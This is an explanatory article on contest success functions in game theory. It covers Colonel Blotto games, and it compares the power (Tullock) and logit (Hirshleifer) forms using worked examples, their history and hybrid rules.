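# Power and Logit Contest Success Functions in Lottery Contests and Blotto Games

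## Contests, battlefields and the rule that picks a winner

In economics and game theory, a contest is a competition in which rivals spend resources to raise their chances of winning a prize. Firms lobby for a licence, candidates campaign for a seat, armies fight over territory, and the losers do not get their spending back. A contest success function (CSF) is the rule that turns all the players' spending into each player's probability of winning. Levine and Mattozzi (2022), in *Success in contests*, compare its role in contest theory to that of the production function in the theory of the firm. Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya (2013), in *Contest functions*, make the same comparison but note two differences: a CSF yields probabilities rather than a definite output, and its inputs work against each other, because one player's effort lowers the other's chance of winning.

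Two families of CSF dominate the literature. In the power form, often named after the economist Gordon Tullock, the chance of winning depends on the ratio of the players' spending, while in the logit form it depends on the difference. Both forms can be used to model a contest for one prize or many simultaneous contests among which players must divide limited resources. The standard model of simultaneous contests with limited resources is the Colonel Blotto game. In its classic version, the player who commits more resources to a battlefield wins it with certainty.

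### The Colonel Blotto game

Two players, A and B, have fixed budgets X_A and X_B of some resource, which they divide among n battlefields without seeing each other's choice. A sends x_i to battlefield i and B sends y_i. Whoever sends more to a battlefield wins its value w_i, and the players split the value if they send equal amounts. Each player wants to maximize the total value they win. Unused resources are worth nothing.

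Suppose there are three battlefields worth 1 each, and each player has 12 units, which can be divided into any fractions. If A spreads them evenly (4, 4, 4) and B knows this, B can send 6, 6, 0 and win two of the three battlefields. But if A knows B will send 6, 6, 0, A can send 7, 0, 5 and win the first and third. B can then beat that with 0, 5, 7.

The players never stop changing their allocations, because every allocation can be beaten in the same way. A player who knows the rival's plan abandons the battlefield where the rival has placed the most units, and uses the units saved to place slightly more than the rival on each of the others. With equal budgets and three battlefields, this always wins two.

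Game theorists call a definite allocation such as 4, 4, 4 a pure strategy. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies, one for each player, from which neither player can gain by changing only their own strategy. The example has no Nash equilibrium in pure strategies, because any player who holds fewer than two battlefields can do better by using the recipe, and the players cannot both hold two of the three battlefields.

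Unequal budgets allow a pure equilibrium only when the inequality is extreme. If A is the richer player and there are three or more battlefields, no pure equilibrium exists as long as X_B is greater than X_A/n (Kovenock and Roberson 2010, *Conflicts with Multiple Battlefields*). Below that point, A can place more than B's whole budget on every battlefield and win them all, whatever B does. With 12 units and three battlefields, A can do this when B has fewer than 4. At exactly 4, the result also requires a rule that gives ties to A. Pure equilibria can also exist when the players value the battlefields differently, so that one side's loss is no longer the other side's equal gain. Hortala-Vallve and Llorente-Saguer (2010), in *Pure strategy Nash equilibria in non-zero sum Colonel Blotto games*, work out which valuations allow this.

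Otherwise the players have to randomise. A mixed strategy is a random draw from several allocations, so a rival who knows the strategy knows the odds but not which allocation will come up. In the example with 12 units each, the equilibrium strategy makes the amount sent to any one battlefield, taken alone, equally likely to be anything from 0 to 8. If A plays this strategy and B sends y units to a battlefield, with y no greater than 8, B wins it with probability y/8. Over the three battlefields, B expects to win 12/8, or 1.5, however B divides the 12 units, as long as no battlefield gets more than 8. Any units above 8 are wasted. B therefore cannot expect to win more than 1.5 battlefields, and neither can A if B randomises in the same way.

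Such a strategy also guarantees A an expected win of at least 1.5 battlefields, even if A announces the randomisation in advance. This is because the game is constant-sum, meaning that the players' winnings always add up to the same total, here 3. *Move Over, Prisoner's Dilemma* (Paarporn and Marden, 2026) traces this property to John von Neumann's minimax theorem, by which a given player gets the same payoff in every equilibrium of a two-player constant-sum game.

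The budget makes this difficult because the three amounts must each be uniform between 0 and 8 but sum to 12 in every draw, so they cannot be independent. Brian Roberson showed in 2006 how to meet both requirements when budgets differ and all battlefields are worth the same. As Kovenock and Roberson restate his result, if B has 9 units against A's 12, A's amounts are still uniform between 0 and 8, while B leaves any given battlefield empty with probability 1/4 and otherwise draws from the same range. On average, B then wins 1.125 battlefields and A wins 1.875. Kovenock and Roberson liken the weaker side's strategy to guerrilla warfare. *Approximate Equilibria in Generalized Colonel Blotto and Generalized Lottery Blotto Games* (Vu, Loiseau and Silva, 2019) reports that nobody had settled whether an equilibrium always exists in the most general version, where battlefields differ in value and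 the players also disagree about those values.

### What counts as a contest success function

In the classic Blotto game, the player who commits more resources to a battlefield wins it, however small the lead. In many real contests, a small lead is less decisive. For example, a firm that slightly outspends its competitor on advertising does not take the whole market. A contest success function (CSF) allows for this by giving each player a probability of winning instead of making one player the certain winner.

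Let p(x, y) be A's chance of winning when A spends x and B spends y. Vu and colleagues require this contest success function to meet only two conditions.

- Both players' chances are at least zero, and together they equal one. B's chance is therefore 1 − p(x, y).
- A player's chance never falls when that player spends more or when the rival spends less.

These conditions don't require smoothness, so a tiny change in spending may produce a large jump in the chance of winning. The winner-take-all rule of the Blotto game therefore qualifies as a CSF. It sets p to 1 when x is greater than y, to 1/2 when they are equal and to 0 when x is smaller. The two chances always sum to one, and spending more never lowers a player's chance. A fair coin toss, with p equal to 1/2 whatever the players spend, also satisfies the conditions. These two rules are the most and least sensitive to spending, and the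 power and logit forms lie between them. Each form has a parameter R that sets how strongly spending affects the outcome, and both approach the winner-take-all rule as R grows.

Jia and colleagues set a stricter condition, that a player's chance of winning must rise strictly with effort until it reaches certainty. Read literally, this excludes the winner-take-all rule, because a player who raises spending from 1 to 2 against a rival's 5 still has no chance of winning. However, they later include that rule among the contest functions as a limiting case. The requirement that chances sum to one also excludes contests that can end in a draw. Jia and colleagues treat these with a separate formula in which, with some probability, neither side takes the prize.

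The choice of function can change which strategy is better. In the earlier example, A allocates 4, 4, 4 and B allocates 6, 6, 0. If a raffle decides each battlefield, a player's chance of winning it equals that player's share of the units sent there. B then wins each of the first two battlefields with probability 0.6 and has no chance in the third. B's expected total falls from 2 battlefields to 1.2, and A's rises from 1 to 1.8. The even split, which lost under the winner-take-all rule, is now the better plan, and a 1958 result of Friedman's shows that it is part of a pure equilibrium. Kovenock and Roberson attribute the difference to random noise, which softens the competition because allocating slightly more than the rival now brings only a slightly larger chance of winning. They add that pure equilibria are common under the raffle, but some objectives, such as those that reward a player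 only when their winnings reach a threshold, can still force players to randomise.

### Costly effort and fixed budgets

Contest models differ in what happens to resources a player does not spend, and results from one kind of model may not hold for another.

In the first kind, spending costs the player money. Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, writes each side's profit as the value of the prize times the chance of winning it, minus the effort spent. With a prize worth w, player A chooses x to make

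w·p(x, y) − x

as large as possible. The decision is how much to spend, and spending nothing may be the best answer.

In the second kind, each player has a fixed budget that is worth nothing unless used. Roberson and Kvasov (2008), in *The Non-Constant-Sum Colonel Blotto Game*, describe the resources in Borel's original game as "use it or lose it". Player A then maximises

w_1·p(x_1, y_1) + … + w_n·p(x_n, y_n), subject to x_1 + … + x_n ≤ X_A.

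The formula has no cost term, so players decide only where to spend. A contest for a single prize becomes trivial because, by the second condition on a CSF, a player is never worse off putting in everything.

The cap on total spending links the battlefields in this setting. Kovenock and Roberson prove that if players simply add up the values they win and pay separately for what they spend on each battlefield, with no overall limit, the game splits into n unrelated contests. Under a fixed budget, a unit sent to one battlefield is unavailable for another, which works much like a price. In an all-pay auction, every bidder pays their own bid and the highest bidder takes the prize. Kovenock and Roberson show that, unless the budgets are too unequal, players in the Blotto game choose how much to send to each battlefield exactly as they would choose a bid in an all-pay auction for a suitably chosen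 prize. In the example with 12 units each, that prize is worth 8 units of the resource.

One model can also combine the two settings. Roberson and Kvasov retain the budgets and the winner-take-all rule but let players keep the value of what they do not spend. Suppose each player again has 12 units for three battlefields, and each unspent unit is worth 1 to its owner. If each battlefield is worth 4, each player spends 6 units on average and keeps the rest. If each battlefield is worth more than 8, both players spend everything, and the equilibrium allocations are those of the ordinary Blotto game. More generally, Kaźmierowski (2024), in *Equilibria of the Colonel Blotto Games with Costs*, finds that every Blotto game with costs is strategically equivalent to a zero-sum Blotto game with one additional battlefield, so methods for computing equilibria of zero-sum Blotto games also work for games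 with costs.

### History and names

The French mathematician Émile Borel introduced the Blotto game in 1921, before von Neumann proved the minimax theorem. According to *An Equilibrium Analysis of the Arad-Rubinstein Game* (2024), Borel considered both a version with a finite number of strategies and a continuous one. The Econometric Society (1953) published an English translation of his note in its journal *Econometrica*. Paarporn and Marden credit the 1921 note with the first solution for three battlefields and equal budgets, while Vu and colleagues credit a 1938 work by Borel and Jean Ville. Paarporn and Marden trace the name Colonel Blotto to a 1950 memorandum that Oliver Gross and Robert Wagner wrote for the US Air Force.

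Probabilistic rules entered this literature through marketing. In 1958 Friedman studied two firms that divide fixed advertising budgets among several markets, with each firm's success in a market depending on its share of the advertising there. This is the Blotto game with the raffle in place of the winner-take-all rule. Tullock's 1980 paper applied the same ratio rule, with an adjustable exponent, to rent-seeking, economists' term for spending resources to win a privilege such as a monopoly or a favourable regulation. The rule became known by Tullock's name. Robson (2005), in *Multi-Item Contests*, points out that Friedman and later marketing scholars had the simple ratio formula well before Tullock made it popular, and that rent-seeking researchers almost entirely overlooked their work.

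In 1989 Jack Hirshleifer argued that Tullock's formula represented only one of two basic families. In the other, success depends on the difference in spending. Hirshleifer's abstract already contains the phrase "Contest Success Function". Skaperdas helped spread the term in the 1990s but no longer remembers why. Jia and colleagues, including Skaperdas, guess in a footnote that it came from Hirshleifer's title.

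The word "logit" has two meanings in this literature. Many CSFs are additive, meaning that a player's chance of winning is f(own spending) divided by the sum of such terms over all players, for some increasing function f. In the power form, f is a power of spending, and in the difference rule it is an exponential. Hirshleifer uses "logit" for the whole additive class and "logistic" for the exponential case, as does Yu (2025) in *Contest success functions with(out) headstarts*. Jia and colleagues use "logit" only for the exponential case, as do Vu and colleagues.

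A reader who confuses the two meanings of "logit" can misread a theorem. Hirshleifer criticises a 1987 paper by Avinash Dixit for apparently assuming that every "logit" contest between unequal players has an equilibrium in which both spend something. There, "logit" means the whole additive class, and Hirshleifer's counterexample is the exponential member of that class.

Here "logit form" means only the exponential rule, and "additive form" means the whole class. Usage of "lottery" also varies, and some authors call a Blotto game a lottery game only when the plain raffle decides each battlefield. Here a lottery Blotto game is any Blotto game in which a probabilistic CSF decides each battlefield.

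## The power form: chances that depend on the ratio of spending

In the power form, player A's chance of winning is

p = b·x^R / (b·x^R + y^R),

where A spends x, B spends y, and both the sensitivity exponent R and the bias b are positive numbers. The bias is an advantage for A if it is above 1 and a handicap if it is below 1. When R and b both equal 1, the formula reduces to the raffle, x/(x + y). Kovenock and Roberson describe this case as a purchase of lottery tickets, followed by a random draw from all the tickets sold. The same picture works for other values. With R = 2, a player who spends x holds x² tickets, so spending of 60 against 40 becomes 3,600 tickets against 1,600. The bias then multiplies A's tickets by b.

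Authors write the bias in different ways. Jia and colleagues give each player a weight, and b is A's weight divided by B's. Vu and colleagues use a number α between 0 and 1, which is A's chance of winning when the players spend equal amounts, so b = α/(1 − α). If A's advantage is in the quality of each unit, the exponent R applies to that advantage too. For example, if one of A's soldiers is worth two of B's, A's spending counts as 2x, and the bias is 2^R, which is 4 when R = 2.

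### The odds and the ratio

The odds of winning are the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing, so a chance of 0.75 means odds of 3 to 1. In the power form they are

p/(1 − p) = b·(x/y)^R.

When A and B spend the same amount, A's odds are b for any R. If A doubles x and B does not respond, A's odds rise by a factor of 2^R, and a 1% increase in x raises them by about R%.

The same line shows that A has an even chance when x/y = b^(−1/R). If b = 2, A needs to spend 25% as much as B at R = 0.5, 50% at R = 1, 71% at R = 2 and 97% at R = 20. A fixed bias in A's favor therefore saves A less money as R rises.

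The odds depend on spending only through the ratio x/y. If both players multiply their spending by the same factor, the factor cancels and A's chance stays the same. Economists call this property scale invariance, or homogeneity of degree zero. Corchón, in *The theory of contests*, interprets it to mean that the chance of winning should not depend on the units of measurement, such as hours or minutes for effort and dollars or euros for investment. He finds this interpretation less clear when effort means attention or the quality of work.

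Scale invariance also implies that an army of 6,000 has the same chance against 4,000 as a platoon of 60 has against 40, although the army's lead is 2,000 soldiers and the platoon's is only 20. This is an empirical assumption about fighting, and it could be false even if everyone agreed on how to count soldiers.

Other formulas also make the chances depend only on the ratio of spending, so singling out the power form requires further axioms. *On Rent Dissipation in Dynamic Multi-battle Contests* (2026) gives the example of Alcalde and Dahm's serial form, in which the larger spender wins with probability 1 − ½(smaller/larger)^α, for some α between 0 and 1. With α = 0.5, the larger spender's chance is 0.59 whether spending is 60 against 40 or 600 against 400.

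### What one more unit of spending buys

The marginal return is the rate at which A's chance rises as x rises, with y held fixed. The logarithm of the odds is a convenient place to start:

ln(p/(1 − p)) = ln b + R·ln x − R·ln y.

When x rises slightly, the right-hand side grows at the rate R/x. A change in the log odds changes the chance itself at the rate p(1 − p). Multiplying the two rates gives

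marginal return = R·p(1 − p)/x.

The term p(1 − p) is largest, at 1/4, when the contest is even, and shrinks towards zero as either player becomes nearly certain to win. The formula divides by x because one more unit of spending is a smaller proportional increase for a player who already spends a lot. If both players double their spending, p does not change and the marginal return halves.

B's marginal return is R·p(1 − p)/y, so the player who spends less gains more from an extra unit. When A spends 60 and B spends 40, B's marginal return is 1.5 times A's for any R and b.

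Whether A's returns diminish depends on R. Differentiating the marginal return once more gives

R·p(1 − p)·[R(1 − 2p) − 1]/x².

Everything outside the square brackets is positive, so the brackets decide the sign. If R is at most 1, then R(1 − 2p) is below 1 whenever A has any chance of winning, and returns diminish throughout. If R exceeds 1, returns increase until

p = (R − 1)/(2R)

and diminish after that. With b = 1, A reaches this inflection point when

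x/y = ((R − 1)/(R + 1))^(1/R).

Hirshleifer derived both conditions. The threshold for p is the same under any bias, but a bias changes the spending ratio at which A reaches it.

Suppose B spends 40 and b = 1. With R = 1, A's first 10 units give A a 0.20 chance of winning, the next 10 add 0.13 and the 10 after that add 0.10. With R = 2, the first 10 units give A only a 0.06 chance, and the next three steps of 10 add 0.14, 0.16 and 0.14. The inflection point is at p = 1/4, which A reaches by spending about 23.

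Hirshleifer considers the position of the inflection point a weakness of the power form as a model of war. He expects an army to gain most when it grows from slightly smaller than the enemy to slightly larger, which would put the point at equal forces. In the unbiased power form it always comes earlier, at 58% of the rival's spending when R = 2, 79% when R = 3 and 92% when R = 5, so the mismatch is serious at moderate R but small at high R. Hirshleifer also cites T. N. Dupuy's curves for Allied and German forces in the Second World War, where the point is generally slightly away from equality. Dupuy attributed this gap to the greater effectiveness of German units. The power form could also produce a slight gap with a high R or a modest bias, so the curves do not rule it out.

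The formula also determines how one player's spending affects the other's incentives. If y stays the same, B's marginal return changes only through p(1 − p), which is largest when the players have equal chances. So when A is already ahead, further spending by A lowers B's marginal return. In a raffle where B spends 40, B's marginal return is 0.63 percentage points per unit when A also spends 40, 0.60 when A spends 60 and 0.51 when A spends 100.

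Sorokin and Matros (2026), in *Suppression and Empowerment in Contests*, call this effect suppression and prove that the unbiased power form has it at every R. They argue that the effect is reversed in some real contests. In a patent race, extra research by the leading firm makes the trailing firm's research less effective when legal protection is strong, but can make it more effective when protection is weak, because knowledge leaks out through imitation and staff who change jobs. No choice of R produces the second pattern, so an economist who models a patent race with the power form rules it out by assumption.

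### From a coin toss to winner-take-all

The table shows an unbiased contest in which A spends 60 and B spends 40. The last two columns give each player's marginal return in percentage points per unit.

| R | A's odds | A's chance | A's marginal return | B's marginal return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.22 | 0.55 | 0.206 | 0.309 |
| 1 | 1.50 | 0.60 | 0.400 | 0.600 |
| 2 | 2.25 | 0.69 | 0.710 | 1.065 |
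| 5 | 7.59 | 0.88 | 0.857 | 1.285 |
| 20 | 3,325 | 0.9997 | 0.010 | 0.015 |

When A outspends B by 60 to 40, A's chance of winning rises steadily with R, but the marginal return to spending rises and then falls almost to zero. At R = 0.5 spending has little influence on the result, and at R = 20 A's lead makes a win almost certain.

Raising R above 1, its value in the raffle, gives the larger spender a more than proportional chance of winning, and lowering it below 1 gives a less than proportional chance. *Contest Dynamics Between Cooperation and Exploitation* (2025) calls exponents above 1 "rich-rewarding" and those below 1 "poor-rewarding". In its model, the winner takes all the resources of both sides. A player with 60 units who fights one with 40 can then expect to hold 55 units afterwards at R = 0.5, 60 at R = 1 and 69 at R = 2. On average, the richer player loses 5 units at R = 0.5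 and gains 9 at R = 2. Exponents above 1 also make equilibria harder to find, and *The Complexity of Tullock Contests* (2024) proves that no pure equilibrium exists when every player's exponent exceeds 2.

As R falls towards 0, (x/y)^R approaches 1 for any positive x and y, so the odds approach b. In the limit, A wins with probability b/(1 + b), whatever positive amounts the two sides spend. Jia and colleagues therefore treat a low R as a sign of a noisy contest.

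As R grows without limit, the odds go to infinity if x is greater than y and to zero if x is smaller, which is the winner-take-all rule. With equal spending the odds remain b at every R, so in the limit the bias matters only when spending is tied. If the advantage instead lies in the quality of each unit, the bias grows with R, and in the limit A wins whenever A's quality-adjusted force is larger. Hirshleifer points out that Frederick Lanchester's equations of combat have this deterministic form.

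The closer the players' spending, the larger R must be before the contest resembles winner-take-all. At R = 20, a player who spends 60 is almost certain to beat one who spends 40, but has only a 0.58 chance against one who spends 59.

### Zero spending

If A spends nothing and B spends any positive amount, A's chance is zero, however small R is. When R is low, spending nothing is therefore much worse than spending almost nothing. At R = 0.01, a player who spends a thousandth of the rival's amount still wins with probability 0.48. Hirshleifer objects to this feature. He reads p as a share of the spoils as well as a probability, and argues that a nation that surrenders without a fight rarely loses everything, because the victor must spend resources to find and extract the spoils.

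If both players spend nothing, the formula gives 0/0, which is undefined, so the modeller has to choose a value. Modellers usually treat this case as a tie. Jia and colleagues set each player's chance at 1/2 in an unbiased contest, as do Kovenock and Roberson. Robson, like Vu and colleagues, allows for bias and uses b/(1 + b), which is A's chance whenever both players spend the same positive amount. Corchón gives each of n players a chance of 1/n.

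None of these choices makes the function continuous at (0, 0). If two positive amounts shrink towards zero in the same proportion, scale invariance keeps A's chance constant. Continuity would require that constant to equal A's chance at (0, 0). This holds for every pair of positive amounts, so A's chance would have to be the same whatever the players spent. Corchón states the general result that any scale-invariant CSF continuous at zero spending must be constant.

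If B spends nothing, A's chance of winning therefore jumps as soon as A spends anything. In an unbiased contest, it rises from 1/2 to 1, whether A spends a cent or a million dollars. Hirshleifer concludes that two players who value the prize and pay for their effort cannot both spend nothing in equilibrium, since either could then guarantee a win by spending a tiny amount.

The jump also creates a technical problem, because a player who faces an undefended battlefield wants to send the smallest positive amount, and no such amount exists. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in the Lottery Colonel Blotto Game* (Liu, Ni and colleagues, 2024) addresses this problem in a raffle game where a leader allocates a budget first and a follower observes the allocation and responds. It awards any battlefield that both players leave empty to the follower, who could have taken it with an arbitrarily small amount. This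 rule guarantees that the follower has a best response.

When B does spend something, A's chance rises from zero without a jump, but the slope at the start depends on R. For very small x the marginal return is approximately

b·R·x^(R−1)/y^R.

As A's spending x approaches zero, the marginal effect of spending on A's chance of winning grows without bound if R is below 1, approaches b/y if R = 1, and approaches zero if R is above 1. In an unbiased contest against a rival who spends 40, spending one unit gives A a 13.7% chance of winning at R = 0.5, 2.4% at R = 1, and 0.06% at R = 2.

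When R ≤ 1, no player leaves a battlefield empty in equilibrium. Robson derives this from the claim that the marginal return at zero is infinite for all such R, but at R = 1 it is b/y, which is finite. The result still holds at R = 1 because if A sent nothing to a battlefield that B had defended, B could cut its own spending there to almost nothing, still win for certain and use the savings elsewhere.

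The finite slope does matter for a player who responds to a fixed allocation. Suppose a raffle decides two battlefields worth 1 each, and A has sent 100 units to one and 1 unit to the other. B has 9 units. B's first unit on the heavily defended battlefield would add about 0.01 to B's expected winnings. On the other battlefield, the marginal return starts at 1 and falls to 0.01 only when B has sent all 9 units. B therefore does best by sending nothing to the heavily defended battlefield. Liu and colleagues compare this kind of response to filling a vessel with water. The follower puts resources where the marginal return is highest until it falls to the level of the next-best battlefield, then spreads them over both. If R were below 1, B would send at least a little to each battlefield.

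## The logit form: chances that depend on the difference in spending

In the logit form, player A's chance of winning is

p = b·e^(Rx) / (b·e^(Rx) + e^(Ry)),

where e is the base of natural logarithms, about 2.718. Dividing the top and bottom by b·e^(Rx) gives

p = 1 / (1 + (1/b)·e^(−R(x − y))).

Spending now matters only through the difference x − y. Plotted against that difference, p follows a logistic curve, an S-shape that starts near zero when A is far behind and levels off near one when A is far ahead. The odds are

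p/(1 − p) = b·e^(R(x − y)).

Each extra unit of spending multiplies A's odds by e^R, however much the players already spend. In the power form, each extra 1% of spending raises the odds by about R%. The examples below use R = 0.05, so one extra unit raises A's odds by about 5% and 14 extra units roughly double them.

A bias in the logit form has the same effect as a fixed number of extra units. A has an even chance when x = y − (ln b)/R, so a bias of 2 is worth about 14 units to A whether B spends 20 or 2,000. In the power form, the same bias lets A have an even chance while spending a fixed percentage less than B.

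### Returns that peak at an even contest

The log odds, ln b + R(x − y), rise at the rate R as x increases. Multiplying by p(1 − p), as for the power form, gives

marginal return = R·p(1 − p).

A's marginal return depends only on the difference between x and y, and B's marginal return is the same. Hirshleifer calls this result "possibly surprising" because it holds however unequal the spending is. When A spends 60 and B spends 40, one more unit adds about 0.98 percentage points to the chance of whichever player spends it. In a raffle, B would gain more than A.

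The marginal return is highest, at R/4, when both players have an even chance. With b = 1, this happens when they spend the same amount. Differentiating again gives

R²·p(1 − p)(1 − 2p),

which is positive when p is below 1/2 and negative when it is above. The player who is behind therefore faces increasing returns and the player who is ahead faces diminishing ones. This is true at every R, unlike in the power form.

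Suppose B spends 40 and b = 1. If A spends nothing, A's chance of winning is 0.12. The first 10 units A spends add 0.06, and the next three steps of 10 add 0.09, 0.11 and 0.12, which brings A's chance to 0.5 when both spend 40. The next four steps add 0.12, 0.11, 0.09 and 0.06, the same gains in reverse order.

The suppression effect that Sorokin and Matros proved for the power form also occurs in the logit form, because both players' marginal returns shrink as the gap in spending grows.

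### Zero spending, equal additions and units

A player who spends nothing still has a chance. If b = 1 and A spends nothing, A's chance is 0.27 when B spends 20, 0.12 when B spends 40 and 0.007 when B spends 100. If neither player spends anything, the formula gives b/(1 + b) without a special rule, and A's chance does not jump when A spends the first cent. This is why Hirshleifer could find equilibria in which one or both players spend nothing. Cubel and Sanchez-Pages (2016) also point out in *An axiomatization of difference-form contest success functions* that no amount of spending makes victory certain.

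Adding the same amount to both players' spending leaves their chances unchanged, because the difference stays the same. Cubel and Sanchez-Pages compare this property, called translation invariance, to absolute measures of income inequality, which don't change when everyone receives the same extra sum. The scale invariance of the power form corresponds to relative measures, which don't change when all incomes grow by the same percentage.

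The exponent Rx must be a pure number, so if x is in dollars, R is a quantity per dollar. Suppose A spends $60, B spends $40 and R is 0.05 per dollar. The difference is $20, so the odds that A wins are e to 1. If an analyst switches to cents but keeps R at 0.05, the difference becomes 2,000 and the calculated odds become e^100 to 1. Dividing R by 100 restores the original odds. Inflation also changes the value of the unit, so an R estimated from one decade's dollars needs adjusting before anyone applies it to another's.

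Rescaling R only corrects for a change of units. If both players actually double their spending, the difference doubles and, with b = 1, A's odds are squared. A's chance of winning rises from 0.73 at 60 against 40 to 0.88 at 120 against 80. Under the logit form, then, larger contests are more decisive when the ratio of spending is the same.

### Comparing the two forms

The table gives A's chance of winning in three unbiased contests.

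| A's spending v B's | Ratio | Difference | Power form, R = 1 | Logit form, R = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 v 40 | 1.50 | 20 | 0.600 | 0.731 |
| 6 v 4 | 1.50 | 2 | 0.600 | 0.525 |
| 160 v 140 | 1.14 | 20 | 0.533 | 0.731 |

Reducing both players' spending to a tenth changes only the logit result, and adding 100 to both changes only the power result. This pattern does not depend on the values of R, which are not comparable because R is a pure number in the power form and a quantity per unit of spending in the logit form. With the logit R set to about 0.02, both forms give the bigger spender a 0.60 chance of winning at 60 against 40. The logit form then gives 0.51 at 6 against 4 and 0.60 at 160 against 140.

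When both players spend close to the same amount z, the power form gives almost the same chances as a logit form with steepness R/z. For spending of 160 against 140, z is about 150, and a logit form with steepness 1/150 gives the higher spender a 0.533 chance of winning, the same as the raffle. Data from close contests at one level of spending therefore cannot be used to determine which form is right. The forms diverge when spending varies widely between contests, or when one player spends close to nothing.

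The similarity has an exact explanation. If ln x and ln y replace x and y in the logit form, e^(R·ln x) becomes x^R, and the result is

b·x^R / (b·x^R + y^R),

which is the power form. Jia and colleagues describe the two forms as equivalent up to this logarithmic transformation. Equal ratios of spending are equal differences in its logarithm, so the power form is a difference form for log spending. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, and a player who spends nothing is therefore infinitely far behind.

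Despite this relationship, equilibria do not carry over from one form to the other, because players pay for x, not for ln x, and their budgets limit the sum of the x_i. A player must multiply x by a fixed factor to raise ln x by a fixed amount, so each increase costs more than the last.

Vu and colleagues call both the power and the logit form "ratio-form" because both divide one player's term by the sum of the players' terms. Cubel and Sanchez-Pages also place the logit form in the ratio family, which is confusing because the logit form depends on the difference in spending.

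### Hirshleifer's military case

Hirshleifer proposed the logit form mainly as a better description of fighting. At any R, the unbiased curve is steepest at equal forces, where he expects an army to gain most from adding forces. He supports this with the saying that God is on the side of the larger battalions. Ewerhart (2021), in *A Typology of Military Conflict Based on the Hirshleifer Contest*, cites Carl von Clausewitz's similar observation that partial successes count for more as a battle nears its turning point.

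Hirshleifer's other argument is about the side that does not fight. He expects the power form to suit battles under ideal conditions, with a uniform battlefield, full information and weapons that never lose effectiveness. He expects the logit form to fit better where the weaker side has sanctuaries, information is poor and the victor becomes tired or distracted, because a defeated side can then keep something.

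The argument is more convincing when p is a share of the spoils than when it is a probability of victory. A country that surrenders may well keep 12% of its wealth, but it is harder to see how an army that never fights could win the war 12% of the time. Hirshleifer offers no data on this.

*The Power of Passivity in the Hirshleifer Contest Under Small Noise* (2025) adds historical support, citing Clausewitz's view that defence is the stronger form of fighting. It follows Hirshleifer in listing medieval Europe, part of the American Civil War and the First World War as periods when defence dominated. These examples show that defenders had an advantage, but not that an army could do well without spending. Armies in the First World War spent enormous resources holding their trenches. A power form with a bias towards the defender could describe the defenders' advantage equally well.

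The most serious objection to the logit form is that it gives an army of 1,000 the same chance against 999 as a squad of 3 has against 2. Hirshleifer himself conceded in *The Macrotechnology of Conflict* (2000), in a passage that Cubel and Sanchez-Pages quote, that with any reasonable amount of randomness the weaker side should do better at 1,000 to 999 than at 3 to 2. The raffle gives the larger side a chance of 0.60 in the small fight and 0.5003 in the large one, while the logit form with R = 0.05 gives 0.512 in both.

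Jia and colleagues give a more practical reason why economists use the logit form less: several standard models have no pure equilibrium under it.

### Attempts to combine the two forms

An ideal rule for Hirshleifer's purposes would make the chance of winning rise fastest when forces are equal, and would also give more even odds at 1,000 against 999 than at 3 against 2. Ewerhart proves that large classes of smooth rules cannot have both properties.

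Consider rules that treat the players symmetrically and have the form

p = G(T(x) − T(y)),

where G is a smooth S-shaped curve and T is an increasing function of spending. If G is the logistic curve and b = 1, then T(x) = R·x gives the logit form and T(x) = R·ln x gives the power form. Because of the symmetry, G is momentarily straight at its midpoint. When x = y, the second derivative of A's chance is therefore

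G′(0)·T″(x).

For returns to switch from increasing to diminishing exactly at equal spending, T″ must be zero there. If T″ is zero at every level of spending, T is a straight line and the chances depend on the difference x − y. The rule then gives 1,000 against 999 the same chances as 3 against 2. With a logarithm, T″ is negative, so returns are already diminishing when A's spending equals its opponent's. Ewerhart's result covers every smooth, symmetric and strictly increasing rule that depends only on the ratio, so a different formula of this kind would not give Hirshleifer a switch at equal spending.

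Alcalde and Dahm's serial form, in which the larger spender wins with probability 1 − ½(smaller/larger)^α, avoids the problem because it is not smooth. The exponent α can be any positive number. When it exceeds 1, A has increasing returns until A's spending equals B's and diminishing returns afterwards. The slope is continuous at that point, but its rate of change jumps. With α = 2 and B spending 40, A's first six steps of 10 add 0.03, 0.09, 0.16, 0.22, 0.18 and 0.10 to A's chance of winning. Since only the ratio matters, the serial form also treats spending of 1,000 against 999 differently from 3 against 2. However, a player who spends nothing against a positive amount is still certain to lose.

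Che and Gale (2000), in *Difference-form contests and the robustness of all-pay auctions*, had a different aim. They wanted a family of contests whose equilibria they could work out at every level of sensitivity to effort. In their rule, the chance changes in a straight line:

p = 1/2 + s(x − y),

with p held at 0 or 1 once the line would go beyond those values. Here s is the marginal return, which is the same for both players as long as neither is certain to win. A lead of 1/(2s) guarantees victory, and Cubel and Sanchez-Pages see a strong connection with auctions in this feature. A player who spends nothing has a chance if the rival spends less than 1/(2s). The rule still depends on the plain difference, so the objection about 1,000 against 999 applies to it as well.

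Cubel and Sanchez-Pages generalise this rule. They first convert each player's spending into an "impact", h(x), and then set

p = 1/2 + ½[h(x) − h(y)],

again held between 0 and 1. With more than two players, each player's chance depends on how far their impact is above or below the average. A linear h gives Che and Gale's rule. If h(x) = β·ln x for both players, the formula becomes

p = 1/2 + (β/2)·ln(x/y),

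which depends only on the ratio. Cubel and Sanchez-Pages use this to show that a difference form can be scale invariant, contrary to what earlier authors had assumed. The difference is then between logarithms of spending, as it is in the power form. The new rule differs from the power form because a large enough ratio makes victory certain. At β = 1, a player wins for certain by outspending the rival by a factor of e.

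The logarithmic rule gains scale invariance, but under it a player who spends nothing always loses to a rival who spends anything, whereas the linear rule can give that player a positive chance. While both players have a chance, the marginal return is β/(2x), which falls as x rises, so the logarithmic rule also lacks Hirshleifer's peak at equal forces.

The table gives A's chance of winning under these three rules. At equal spending, the value of s makes Che and Gale's line as steep as the earlier logit curve.

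| Rule | 60 v 40 | 6 v 4 | 160 v 140 | 0 v 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Che and Gale's linear rule, s = 0.0125 | 0.750 | 0.525 | 0.750 | 0.250 |
| Alcalde and Dahm's serial form, α = 2 | 0.778 | 0.778 | 0.617 | 0 |
| Cubel and Sanchez-Pages's logarithmic rule, β = 1 | 0.703 | 0.703 | 0.567 | 0 |

### When each form is suitable

The power form is the natural choice when a player who does not take part cannot win. Someone who buys no raffle tickets has no chance, and neither does a firm in a patent race that does no research. The power form also suits comparisons between contests of very different sizes, if there is reason to think that a 50% advantage has about the same effect in each. Cubel and Sanchez-Pages consider scale invariance desirable when effort is measured in money or in military units such as battalions.

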